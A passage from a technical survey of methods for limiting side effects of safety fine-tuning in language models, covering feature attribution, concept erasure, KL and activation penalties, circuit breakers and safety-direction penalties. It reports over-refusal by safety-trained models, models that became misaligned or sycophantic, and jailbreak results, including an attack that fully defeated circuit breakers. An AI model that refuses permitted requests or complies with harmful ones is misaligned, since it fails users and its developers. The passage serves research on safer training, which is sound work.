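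A trainer can search more finely with SAE features by running the same prompts through the model before and after training, then ranking the features by how much their average activation differs. However, the specification has to exist before the penalised training starts, so this comparison requires a trial run without the penalty. The model may learn the over-broad mechanism during the trial run, in which case the top-ranked features will be the wrong ones to let change.

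### Large changes and causes

The features that change most are not necessarily the ones that produce the behaviour, even in a well-behaved trial run. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) compared ranking features by change with ranking them by attribution, an estimate of how much each feature contributed to a particular reply, in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog.

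An exact measurement would replace a feature's activation with its average value, run the model again and see how much less likely the reply became. Their SAEs typically have about two million features, too many to test one by one. They therefore approximate the result from the gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

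Here $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on the reply. The first bracket measures how strongly the reply's loss responds to the feature, and the second measures how far the feature is above its usual level, so the score is high only when both are large.

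For example, suppose one feature is 4 units above its average with a gradient of −0.01, and another is 0.5 units above with a gradient of −0.8. Their scores are 0.04 and 0.40. The first feature is eight times as far from its average, but the second contributes ten times as much to the reply.

To isolate one behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled a good and a bad reply to the same prompt, subtracted one reply's scores from the other's, and averaged the differences over many such pairs. This needs only one model, provided it shows the behaviour only some of the time. They advise using the model's own replies, because the aim is to explain what it did.

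Their first model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more generally. They used 35 pairs of replies to select the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. They also selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between this model and an aligned one. Then they tested every feature in both groups by steering, which means adding or subtracting the feature's direction while the model generates text. They subtracted it in the misaligned model to see whether the misbehaviour decreased, and added it in the aligned model to see whether misbehaviour appeared. GPT-5 graded the replies.

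More of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, in both directions, than those chosen by activation change, and their average effect was larger. The same was true for 148 pairs from a second model, which sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. The authors expect ranking by activation change to do even worse after broader training, where more features change for unrelated reasons. Safety training is often broad, but the authors only examined existing models and did not train any with a penalty.

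Steering provides evidence that neither ranking can provide alone, because researchers change the feature and observe how the model responds. The attribution score is only an approximation, and it fails when the gradient varies a lot between the feature's current value and its average. Steering random features at the same strength is a necessary control, as it was in the sycophancy experiments.

A feature can pass the causal test and still be a poor target. In both of OpenAI's cases, the same feature had the highest attribution score. Adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature tested. But the ordinary texts that activated it most were long political arguments, and OpenAI named it the "provocative" feature. Training that allowed unlimited change to it might make a model politer but worse at writing about politics. Causal tests therefore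 have to include near misses, to show what else the feature controls.

### Whether harmful concepts can be separated

All these methods assume that the model has an internal feature or direction for the target that is separate from what should be kept. Yang and colleagues challenge this assumption in *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* (ICML 2026). They treat safety as erasing a harmful concept from activations, and ask whether an edit can remove the concept completely without damaging benign use.

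In the linear case, *LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest edit that removes a concept from a model's activations. The edited activations must have zero covariance with the concept's label, so no linear classifier can detect the concept. Directions unrelated to the concept stay as they were. Zero covariance is weaker than full independence, so a non-linear classifier may still recover the concept. *LEACE* tests the method by removing part-of-speech information and leaves tests on much narrower concepts to future work.

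Yang and colleagues state an impossibility theorem for the non-linear case. They assume that the activations have finite variance and carry some information about a concept with a fixed set of values, and they measure damage as the average squared distance between old and new activations. According to the theorem, any edit, linear or not, that makes the activations fully independent of the concept does more damage than replacing every activation with their average, which would erase everything.

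The theorem as stated in the 2025 version is too strong, and a small example contradicts it. Let an activation have two independent entries, $u$ for the subject and $c$ for the harmful concept, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Setting $c$ to zero removes the concept completely, keeps $u$, and causes an average squared change of 1. Replacing both entries with their averages, which are both zero, causes a change of 2. The proof wrongly treats an edited activation that is independent of the concept as constant once the concept is known, when it can still vary with the subject.

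Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that non-linear erasure can remove a concept and keep all other information if the concept is statistically independent of that information and the original activation can be recovered exactly from the erased version plus the concept's value. Real training only approximates these conditions. When the concept is not independent of the other information, some of what should be kept also reveals the concept, so erasure and preservation cannot both be perfect. In their simulations, a small departure from independence caused only a small loss.

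*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reaches the same limit for image generators. It derives the minimum damage to neighbouring concepts for each level of erasure, and the results of thirteen existing methods were consistent with that limit. So entanglement rules out a clean target, while non-linearity alone does not. Weapons questions are entangled with chemistry because nearly all of them contain some chemistry.

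Teaching refusal also requires a smaller change than erasing a concept. To refuse weapons questions, a model must still tell them from harmless ones, so the concept has to stay in its activations. Training the model to make this distinction and respond differently may be possible even where no edit could remove the concept cleanly. The theoretical limits apply most directly when the goal is to remove knowledge.

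### Concept concentration as a remedy

Yang and colleagues propose making the concept easier to separate before editing it. Their method, COCA, rewrites the training replies so that the model reasons about the request, lists the concepts in it, and checks whether any are unsafe before refusing or answering. GPT-4o wrote the added steps for both harmful and helpful examples.

Their mathematical argument for the method is limited. It adds a harmfulness classifier to the model and shows, with approximations, that the covariance between the activations and the harmfulness label lines up with the classifier's direction. For a yes-or-no label, this covariance is always a single direction, so the result does not rule out further information that only a non-linear classifier could find. The authors also acknowledge that their experiments differ from this setup, since they trained ordinary models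 without the added classifier.

The experimental results are better. With LoFiT on Llama 3.1 8B, average jailbreak success fell from 44.9% to 10.4%, while the average score on mathematics and coding tests rose from 43.6 to 44.3. In Qwen 2.5 7B, refusals of the safe XSTest prompts fell from 32.8% to 21.2%. Replacing the specific concepts with one generic label made every type of jailbreak more successful. However, an existing method that also trains on written safety reasoning had a jailbreak success rate of 17.1% on Llama and 18.6% on Qwen, compared with 16.9% for COCA on Qwen. Much of the gain may therefore come from reasoning before the reply, whether or not that reasoning concentrates the concept.

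COCA would also be hard to combine with a faithfulness penalty, because it teaches the model to write a safety check before every reply, even when someone asks for a card game for a children's party. A KL penalty on whole replies would apply to this new format on every retained prompt. A trainer who wants the format has to specify it as an intended change and compare only the final answers. But the final answers can change too. When asked "How do I make my wife explode with laughter?", a COCA model found no unsafe concept but replied with advice about respectful humour instead of a joke. The over-refusal test looks for refusal phrases, so it would miss this change.

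### Evidence from weights and activations

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for separate safety directions in five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They mainly wanted to preserve safety during fine-tuning for other purposes, but they also examined how safety training changes the weights.

They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and ranked the directions of the difference by size. Then they fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics or on harmful replies, and kept only the part of this new change along the top-ranked directions. For comparison, they kept the part along an equal number of directions picked at random from the same ranking. The figures below are for a quarter of the directions. GPT-4o mini scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

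| | Aligned model | Full fine-tuning | Top quarter kept | Random quarter kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, mathematics accuracy | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics accuracy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 7B, harmfulness | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

In the Qwen model, the top directions strengthened useful and harmful learning by similar proportions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are generally influential and do not encode safety. In Llama 2, the top directions strengthened harmful learning clearly more than random directions did, but strengthened mathematical learning only slightly more. When the researchers fine-tuned on a mixture of mathematics and harmful replies and removed the top directions from the resulting change, harmfulness and mathematical ability fell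 together.

They also measured how much the main directions of different weight changes overlap. If safety had its own region, the changes from alignment and harmful fine-tuning should overlap there, since they move safety in opposite directions, but that pair never had the largest overlap. For models trained only on safe replies, the largest overlap was between the safety change and the mathematics change. Part of that overlap may come from the set-up, because training a base model on questions and answers also teaches it to answer questions.

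The results for activations were similar. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics problems. Replacing the mathematics problems with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones did not change this result in the one model tested. But this measure compares the spaces that activations occupy, and two groups in the same space can still be easy to tell apart. If all harmful prompts lay at 1 on a line and all harmless ones at −1, the overlap would be complete, but a single threshold would separate them.

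Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along one direction can strongly control refusal in a particular model, but they argue that this does not establish a stable region that contains only safety. Their claim is compatible with the earlier finding that safety training acts mainly on unsafe inputs, since that finding came largely from an artificial language. A specification should therefore treat candidate directions as specific to one model at one stage of training, and the trainer should test them again after further training. The specification's sets of inputs are more dependable because they do not rely on any account of the model's internals.

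### A specification for the weapons questions

For the chemistry example, the intended behaviour could be: "Refuse practical help with making, obtaining or using a chemical weapon, however the request is phrased. Answer everything else as before." The inputs could then be as follows.

| Inputs | Examples | Wanted behaviour | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Requests for production steps, in technical terms, in everyday words, or as a scene in a novel | Refuse | Safety loss |
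| Near misses | The equation for ammonia; which cleaning products not to mix; first aid after exposure; how inspectors verify that a stockpile is gone | Answer as the reference model does | Retain set |
| Unrelated | Recipes, tax questions, code, summaries of news reports | Answer as the reference model does | Retain set |
| Other harmful requests | A phishing email; a forged prescription | Refuse as the reference model does | Retain set |
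| Disputed | Requests on which reviewers disagree | Undecided | Neither |

Each target request should have at least one near miss with similar vocabulary and form, so that the model can't choose the right response from those features alone. For example, a harmful chemistry question framed as part of a novel needs a harmless counterpart framed the same way, or the model may learn to refuse fiction. The trainer also sets aside part of every group for testing, including every example of at least one type of disguise.

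To find candidate features, the trainer collects target prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, and samples both kinds of reply. The trainer then ranks the features by how much their attribution differs between refusals and answers. The table shows how a trainer might classify four plausible candidates.

| Candidate feature | Expected test result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
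| Chemical vocabulary | Active on targets and near misses; adding it increases refusals of both | Charge for change |
| Intent to injure people | Active on targets in any wording; adding it increases refusals of targets but hardly affects near misses | Allow change |
| General refusal | Active whenever the model refuses; adding it increases refusals of everything | Allow change on targets, charge for it on the retain set |
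| Reply length | Changes greatly in the trial run; steering does not affect refusal | Charge for change |

A candidate feature qualifies as intended only if it affects target requests clearly more than random features do at the same strength, and the effect holds when the request contains no chemical terms. The trainer also subtracts the feature to see whether the model refuses fewer target requests. If no candidate passes, it is better to leave internal targets out of the specification and penalise changes in output on the retain set, because a penalty that exempts the wrong feature would let the over-broad mechanism develop.

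## Penalising change in outputs and whole activations

The two simplest penalties need only a retain set and the reference model, not a list of approved directions or features. One compares the next-token predictions of the model being trained with those of the reference model, and the other measures the distance between the two models' activations.

### KL divergence on the retain set

For a retain set $R$ of prompts $x$ with replies $y$, the output penalty is

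$$P_{\text{KL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim R}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the length of the reply in tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of it before position $t$. Both models receive the same prompt and stored reply, and the penalty compares their predictions at every position. The reply serves only as context, so the penalty does not reward the trained model for predicting the reply's actual next token.

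Suppose a user asks which cleaning products not to mix. The reference model refuses with probability 0.02 and the trained model with probability 0.20. If answering and refusing are the only two options, the divergence is

$$0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.20} + 0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.80} \approx -0.046 + 0.199 = 0.153 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. This is the forward direction, KL(reference || trained), which weights each option by the reference model's probability. The reverse direction, KL(trained || reference), gives 0.298 for the same shift.

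The choice of direction matters most once training has gone badly wrong. The gradient of the forward KL with respect to a token's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability, is $p_\theta - p_{\text{ref}}$. For the refusal in this example, the forward gradient is 0.18 and the reverse gradient is 0.40. But if the trained model refuses with probability 0.999, the forward gradient is 0.98 and the reverse gradient is only about 0.01, so only the forward KL strongly corrects a model that has almost stopped answering.

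Reverse KL is common in reinforcement learning, where the trainer samples replies from the model being trained. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses forward KL on replies that the reference model wrote, and contrasts it with the reverse KL in GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method.

The reference model's probabilities are constants, so gradients flow only through the trained model, from its logits back through every layer with trainable weights. The trainer can keep a second copy of the model in memory or save the reference predictions in advance. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per number, the saved predictions for one reply of 1,000 tokens fill 300 megabytes. With low-rank adapters, the trainer can avoid both by switching the adapter off, which turns the trained model back into the reference model for an extra pass.

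### Equal outputs from different activations

A KL of zero on a retained prompt does not mean that nothing has changed inside the model. Suppose one entry $s$ of an activation measures how closely a request resembles the weapons questions, and later layers turn it into the log-odds of refusal as

$$-3.89 + 10\,\text{ReLU}(s-1)$$

Training adds 0.9 to $s$ whenever a request contains chemical vocabulary. On a retained chemistry question, $s$ rises from 0 to 0.9. This is still below the threshold of 1, so the model refuses with probability 0.02 both before and after training. The KL and its gradient are therefore zero, although the squared change in the activation is 0.81. A KL penalty on this question does nothing to prevent the change on another harmless chemistry question, where $s$ rises from 0.5 to 1.4 and the probability of refusal rises from 0.02 to 0.53.

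Identical predictions on all inputs would be stronger evidence. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) builds on a known theorem about models that compute each logit as the dot product of a last-layer activation and a vector for the token. If two such models make identical predictions on every input, and one model's activations and token vectors each span the whole space, then the two models' last-layer activations are the same up to an invertible linear map. The theorem does not cover earlier layers, where the chemistry example takes place.

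The guarantee also fails when the predictions are only nearly identical. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose KL divergence shrinks towards zero while their activations stay fixed and are not linear transformations of each other. This is possible because KL gives almost no weight to very unlikely tokens. If the reference model gives a token a probability of one in a million and training reduces it to one in a trillion, the token's log-odds fall by 13.8, but the forward KL is about 0.000013 nats.

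Nielsen and colleagues prove that KL limits the change in logits if neither model gives any token a probability below some threshold τ. The mean squared distance between the two sets of logits is then at most $4(\ln\tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 0.00001, so the multiplier is at least 53 million and the limit is useless in practice.

They also trained student networks to imitate a teacher on synthetic and image data. Students trained to match the teacher's logits were better than students trained with KL at preserving concepts that a linear classifier could read from the teacher's activations. The experiments did not involve language models or safety training. Safety training starts from an exact copy of the reference model, so it is probably less likely to lose such concepts. The results are still a reason to consider penalising the squared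 difference in logits as an alternative to KL.

### Squared distance between activations

The activation penalty compares the models at a chosen set of layers $S$:

$$P_{\text{act}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim R}\left[\sum_{\ell\in S}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h^{\theta}_{\ell,t} - h^{\text{ref}}_{\ell,t}\big\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $t$ runs over the tokens the trainer wants to compare, in the prompt, the reply or both. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) uses the same kind of sum for the opposite purpose, protecting safety during other fine-tuning, and restricts it to a few refusal directions, whereas the formula above covers the whole activation. In the chemistry example, the formula would detect the change of 0.81 before any output changed.

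The gradient at layer ℓ is proportional to the difference between the two activations. It reaches the weights that produced the activation but none of the weights in later layers. If those later layers are trainable, they can learn to refuse chemistry questions while the penalty stays at zero. A trainer can prevent this by freezing the layers after the last penalised one or by adding a KL term. Activations need less storage than full predictions. Activations with 4,096 entries at two layers take about 16 megabytes for 1,000 tokens.

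The larger weakness of squared distance is that it treats every direction as equally important. Suppose an activation has 4,096 entries of typical size 1, and each unit of movement along the refusal direction adds 1 to the log-odds of refusal. Moving 2.5 units raises the probability of refusal from 0.02 to 0.20, as in the cleaning products example. The squared distance is about 6.3, or 0.15% of the activation's squared length. A movement of the same size in a direction that has no effect on later layers gets the same penalty. The penalty can also be very large when the outputs stay the same, as they would if training doubled an activation and halved the weights that multiply it.

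### A boundary inside one topic

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, used a KL penalty in safety training meant to make Qwen3-8B refuse requests for political propaganda and targeted persuasion but still answer factual questions about politics. Their method is called boundary-aware self-distillation because the model learns from its own replies and the training data mark the boundary between the two kinds of request.

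To produce the refusals, they placed an instruction to refuse before each harmful prompt and kept the replies that WildGuard, a safety classifier, recognised as refusals. Harmful examples contribute an ordinary training loss on these refusals. Harmless examples contribute forward KL from the frozen model, which the team computed by switching the adapter off. They combined the two parts by number of tokens, which amounts to

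$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n_h+n_b}\left[\sum_{\text{harmful tokens}} -\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \;+ \sum_{\text{harmless tokens}} D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta)\right]$$

where $n_h$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless tokens. The amount of harmless text therefore does the work of λ.

The test has 1,539 pairs of prompts, generated from a separate source and kept out of training. Each pair has a harmless prompt and a harmful one about the same event or institution. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that the agency enforced the policy maliciously and deserves condemnation. A model that has only learned to refuse political topics does well on the harmful prompts but badly on the harmless ones.

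The figures below are percentages after twelve epochs, or passes through the data. The last column is the average rate of unsafe replies on three general safety benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Harmful halves refused | Harmless halves refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only, no penalty | 95.6 | 63.6 | 70.0 | 0.2 |
| Refusals, KL on 5,000 general prompts | 90.6 | 53.0 | 13.2 | 18.5 |
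| Refusals, KL on the same prompts and 5,000 boundary prompts | 87.8 | 4.6 | 13.2 | 18.2 |

The first row averages two runs and uses a slightly different set of refusals, so its comparison with the second row is approximate, but the difference between the columns is large. KL on general harmless prompts removed most of the over-refusal on XSTest but left the model refusing more than half of the harmless political questions. KL on boundary prompts then almost eliminated those refusals and had no effect on XSTest, but it also reduced refusals on the harmful halves by about three percentage points. A second model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, showed the same pattern. Its refusals of the harmless halves fell from 82.0% to 28.7%, while its XSTest figure rose from 18.0% to 19.2%.

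The last column shows how often the model gave unsafe replies on the general benchmarks, which was 26.3% of the time before training. Training on political refusals without the penalty reduced this to almost nothing, but adding the penalty removed most of that improvement. Much of the apparent safety gain had come from refusing indiscriminately. The training was meant to change only the model's behaviour on political persuasion, so the penalty worked as intended. A developer who also wanted general safety would have to include other harmful requests in the main loss.

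Repeating three of the training recipes with a second random seed changed the refusal rate on the harmless halves by at most 6.5 percentage points, far less than the 48-point fall between the last two rows. But the evidence covers a single topic, and WildGuard both selected the training refusals and scored the refusal tests. The comparisons also vary the data while keeping the KL loss for all harmless examples, so they show how much the choice of retain set matters but not whether KL works better than ordinary training on the same harmless prompts.

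### Why protection stops at the edge of the retain set

A penalty averaged over a retain set produces a gradient only from inputs in that set. It protects other inputs only if a change that would affect them also affects an input in the set.

A small example with one layer shows how this happens. Suppose an activation has three entries, which mark whether the input is a question, contains chemistry and asks for a weapon. A cooking question is then (1, 0, 0), a chemistry homework question is (1, 1, 0) and a weapons question is (1, 1, 1). Safety training has to find a direction $v$ that adds 1 to a refusal score for weapons questions. If the retain set contains only cooking questions, the penalty requires the score for (1, 0, 0) to stay at zero. The shortest $v$ that meets both conditions is (0, 0.5, 0.5), which also adds 0.5 to the score for chemistry homework. Adding more cooking questions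 or increasing the penalty weight would not change this solution. Adding homework to the retain set leaves (0, 0, 1) as the only solution, which keeps the homework score at zero.

A real model has many layers and less tidy activations, but the general prompts in the political experiment served much the same purpose as the cooking questions.

The choice of replies matters as well as the choice of prompts, because the penalty compares the models only in the contexts that the stored replies provide. López-Ávila and colleagues first took their general harmless replies from an existing dataset written by another model. When they replaced these with Qwen3-8B's own replies to almost the same prompts, and checked that none was a refusal, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2% after four epochs. The form of the penalty was practically the same in both runs. One plausible explanation is that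 Qwen3-8B reasons in writing before it answers, and comparing the models along another model's reasoning reveals little about where its own reasoning would lead. The check for refusals may also have contributed.

### KL and benign training examples

Adding harmless requests paired with normal answers to the training data leaves the same gap in coverage, as Xue and colleagues found in their Alpaca runs. The two methods impose different requirements on the model for the prompts they do cover.

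An ordinary training example treats the stored answer as the only right one. In the cleaning-products example, its gradient pushes the probability of refusal down from 0.20, past the reference model's 0.02, towards zero. Training on the stored answer can correct a mistake in the reference model, but it also teaches the writer's style and content. A KL penalty stops lowering the probability of refusal once it is back at 0.02. It preserves the reference model's whole distribution, including other answers that model might have given.

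When the reference model itself writes the answers, the two methods have the same goal. Averaged over replies sampled from the reference model, the ordinary loss equals the forward KL plus a constant:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}[-\log p_\theta(y)] = D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta) + H(p_{\text{ref}})$$

The constant $H(p_{\text{ref}})$ is the entropy of the reference model's predictions, which training cannot change. The KL term gives a less noisy version of the signal from stored replies, because it uses all the probabilities at every position, while each reply is a single sample from the distribution.

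Lee and colleagues tested this substitution during safety training of Qwen3-0.6B. Their basic method trains on the model's own refusals of harmful prompts and normal answers to harmless ones. The variant replaces the loss on the harmless answers with forward KL. Their safety score, which averages harmful-reply rates on three benchmarks with over-refusal on XSTest, improved from 29.65% with the basic method to 26.4% with the variant (lower is better). Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 43.97% to 45.5%, compared with 44.95% before safety training. Including data generation, the variant took 3.45 hours and the basic method 3.05. This direct comparison favours KL, but the differences are modest and it covers only one very small model. Because the safety score is an average, it is also unclear whether the gain came from fewer harmful replies or fewer needless refusals.

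### Circuit breakers

An earlier method held activations in place instead of outputs. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to interrupt a model while it was producing a harmful reply. Their intended change was that the activations behind such a reply should no longer resemble the original ones. They wrote the two loss terms as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} = \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h^{\text{ref}}(x_s),\, h^{\theta}(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \big\|h^{\text{ref}}(x_r) - h^{\theta}(x_r)\big\|_2$$

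where $x_s$ is harmful text and $x_r$ comes from the retain set. The first term reaches zero once the new activation is at right angles to the old one. The second is the activation penalty without the square, so its pull has the same strength however small the remaining difference is.

At step $t$ of $T$, the harmful term has weight $\alpha(1 - t/2T)$ and the retain term has weight $\alpha t/2T$. For Llama 3 8B, α was 10, so the weights began at 10 and 0 and ended at 5 each. Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained adapters only up to layer 20, so no later layer could undo the protection. For Llama 3, the retain set contained ordinary conversations, the XSTest prompts and extra examples of refusals. Leaving out the refusals reduced attack success further, from 2.5% to 0.6%, but damaged the model's general abilities.

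With the full retain set, average success across ten test conditions, nine of them attacks, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the score on a standard set of capability tests fell only from 68.8 to 68.3. Refusals on 500 ordinary user requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. The harmful term does not depend on the length of an activation, and the lengths often grew dramatically on harmful replies. Under attack, the models often lapsed into meaningless text, which stops the harm but is not the refusal a developer might have specified.

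Schwinn (2024) later reached 100% attack success in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* by optimising the input vectors directly. Zou and colleagues had reported that this type of attack mostly failed.

In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined the side effects more closely by training Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers against jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation. General knowledge and mathematics scores each fell by less than one point, but over-refusal rose sharply on all four benchmarks. Some harmless questions, such as one about how methamphetamine harms the body, had activations mixed in with those of harmful requests, and the training disrupted both.

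To fix this, they add such borderline questions, with helpful answers, to the retain set. They also add a third loss term that pushes the activations of refusals to harmful requests towards being orthogonal to those of the borderline answers. The table gives percentages for Llama 3 8B.

| | Before training | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of one multi-turn attack (ActorAttack) | 58.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
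| Over-refusal, XSTest | 6.8 | 23.6 | 8.4 |
| Over-refusal, OKTest | 9.0 | 27.7 | 14.0 |
| Over-refusal, OR-Bench | 8.0 | 36.0 | 8.0 |
| Over-refusal, PHTest | 13.7 | 52.0 | 28.7 |

The protection against this attack was equally strong without most of the extra refusals, so it did not depend on them. Lu and colleagues changed the retain set and the loss together, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Over-refusal on PHTest remained twice as high as before training, even with borderline questions in the retain set.

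## Penalising change in chosen directions, features or weights

A penalty on whole activations is as large for a change that no later layer uses as for one that turns an answer into a refusal. A selective penalty applies only to changes in directions, features or weights that the trainer has picked. Training can change the rest of the model without penalty, including anything the trainer failed to pick.

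### A penalty along one direction

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* tests a penalty that protects a model's existing safety during reasoning training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 10,000 worked solutions to mathematics, coding and general reasoning problems. The solutions contained nothing harmful, yet the trained models complied with about twice as many harmful requests as before. Probes on the activations could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, so the models still recognised harm but had become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

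The team therefore looked for a direction tied to the decision to refuse. They took 520 harmful requests, paired each with a refusal and with a compliant reply, and recorded the activation at the last token of each version. The difference between the average activations for refusals and for compliant replies, scaled to length 1, gave a safety direction $\hat{s}_\ell$ for each layer. Both replies follow the same request, so the topic largely cancels out in the difference. However, every refusal used the same wording, so the direction may partly reflect it.

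The displacement at layer ℓ is the part of the change in activation that lies along this direction, and the Safety-Direction Penalty (SDP) adds its mean square to the ordinary training loss:

$$d_\ell = (h^{\theta}_\ell - h^{\text{ref}}_\ell)\cdot \hat{s}_\ell, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M} d_\ell^2$$

Here $M$ is the set of penalised layers and γ is the penalty weight, which the researchers set to 0.5. Squaring the displacement penalises movement towards refusal as much as movement away from it. The researchers computed the displacement by running each reasoning example with the adapter on and again with it off. They used harmful requests to help find the direction, but not in the training. The figures below are percentages.

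| | 3B before | 3B, reasoning training | 3B, with SDP | 7B before | 7B, reasoning training | 7B, with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled (HEx-PHI) | 10.0 | 20.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| Safety knowledge (SafetyBench) | 69.1 | 57.9 | 69.6 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 79.4 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | 29.7 | 28.6 | 25.9 | 33.3 | 35.7 | 31.3 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 15.0 |

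Both safety scores returned to about their starting level. The effect on reasoning is less clear. The science scores fell below their starting level in both models, and the mathematics test has only 30 problems, so changes in its score are weak evidence.

The 3B model's replies also make its recovery look worse. With the penalty, it counted as refusing 270 of 300 harmful requests, but the researchers classified only 89 of these replies as ordinary refusals. The other 181 were repetitive loops of reasoning, 56 of which contained some harmful content. The penalty had kept the activations near their old position along the safety direction, but it had not preserved the way the model refused.

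The penalty's effect depended heavily on which layers it covered. In the 7B model, penalising layers 15 to 19 was enough, and extending the penalty to layers 15 to 23 raised the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled from 11.3% to 19.3%. In the 3B model, penalising layers 20 to 26 reduced displacement in those layers almost to zero, but the later layers moved as far as they had without a penalty, and the model still fulfilled 18.7% of harmful requests. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 lowered that share to 10.0%.

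The penalty weight, γ, had no such clear effect. The 3B model fulfilled 7.7% of harmful requests at γ = 0.01, 10.3% at 0.05, 18.0% at 0.1, 10.0% at 0.5, 9.3% at 1 and 13.3% at 5. This irregular pattern suggests that chance differences between runs are large, and that small differences in the main results are weak evidence.

In these two models, a penalty computed on mathematics also protected the model on harmful requests. The researchers argue that this happens because the same adapter weights act on every input. The formula doesn't guarantee it, however, because an adapter can leave the safety direction unchanged on mathematics and still move it on a request for ransomware. The researchers also tried reasoning training on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, on one model each from the Gemma and Ministral families, and on a second dataset for the 3B model. None of these runs reduced safety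 while preserving reasoning, so the researchers did not test the penalty on them.

### The reverse form for safety training

Safety training is supposed to move the model along a refusal direction, at least on harmful requests. SDP would penalise that movement and no other. The reverse form leaves movement in the intended direction unpenalised and penalises only movement orthogonal to it.

Write $\Delta h$ for the change in an activation and $\hat{s}$ for the intended direction, with length 1. Pythagoras' theorem splits the squared change into two parts:

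$$\|\Delta h\|^2 = \underbrace{(\Delta h\cdot\hat{s})^2}_{\text{along}} + \underbrace{\|\Delta h - (\Delta h\cdot\hat{s})\,\hat{s}\|^2}_{\text{across}}$$

Suppose training moves an activation by 2 along the direction and by 10 orthogonal to it. Before multiplying by the penalty weight, the SDP penalty is 4, the orthogonal form is 100, and the whole-activation penalty is 104. The SDP gradient has magnitude 4 and opposes only the movement along the direction. The gradient of the orthogonal form has magnitude 20 and opposes only the orthogonal movement, so it does not oppose the refusal.

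The exemption should apply only to target inputs. If the teacher's question about ammonia moves by 2 along the refusal direction, an exemption that covers all inputs makes this free, although it is the over-refusal that the trainer wants to avoid. A workable penalty therefore has two terms:

$$P = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big\|(I - UU^\top)\,\Delta h\big\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big\|\Delta h\big\|^2$$

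The columns of $U$ are the intended directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Multiplying the change by $I - UU^\top$ removes the part that lies along them. On the ammonia question, the second term adds the full 4.

This form is strict because it penalises change in everything the trainer does not exempt. In an activation with 4,096 entries, a random change has on average only 1/4,096 of its squared length along any one direction, so exempting that direction barely reduces the penalty on random change. The exemption matters only for movement along the exempted direction, so the trainer has to identify that direction accurately. If the change needed for refusal lies at a cosine of 0.71 to the exempted direction, a needed movement of length 2 still incurs a penalty of about 2, instead of 4 with no exemption.

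Once a model's earlier layers have determined that it will refuse, its later layers have to prepare different words, which moves their activations in many directions. These movements are part of the intended change, but the orthogonal form would also penalise them if a trainer applied it at every layer. It makes more sense to apply it at one or two middle layers and use a KL penalty on the retain set to cover what the later layers do.

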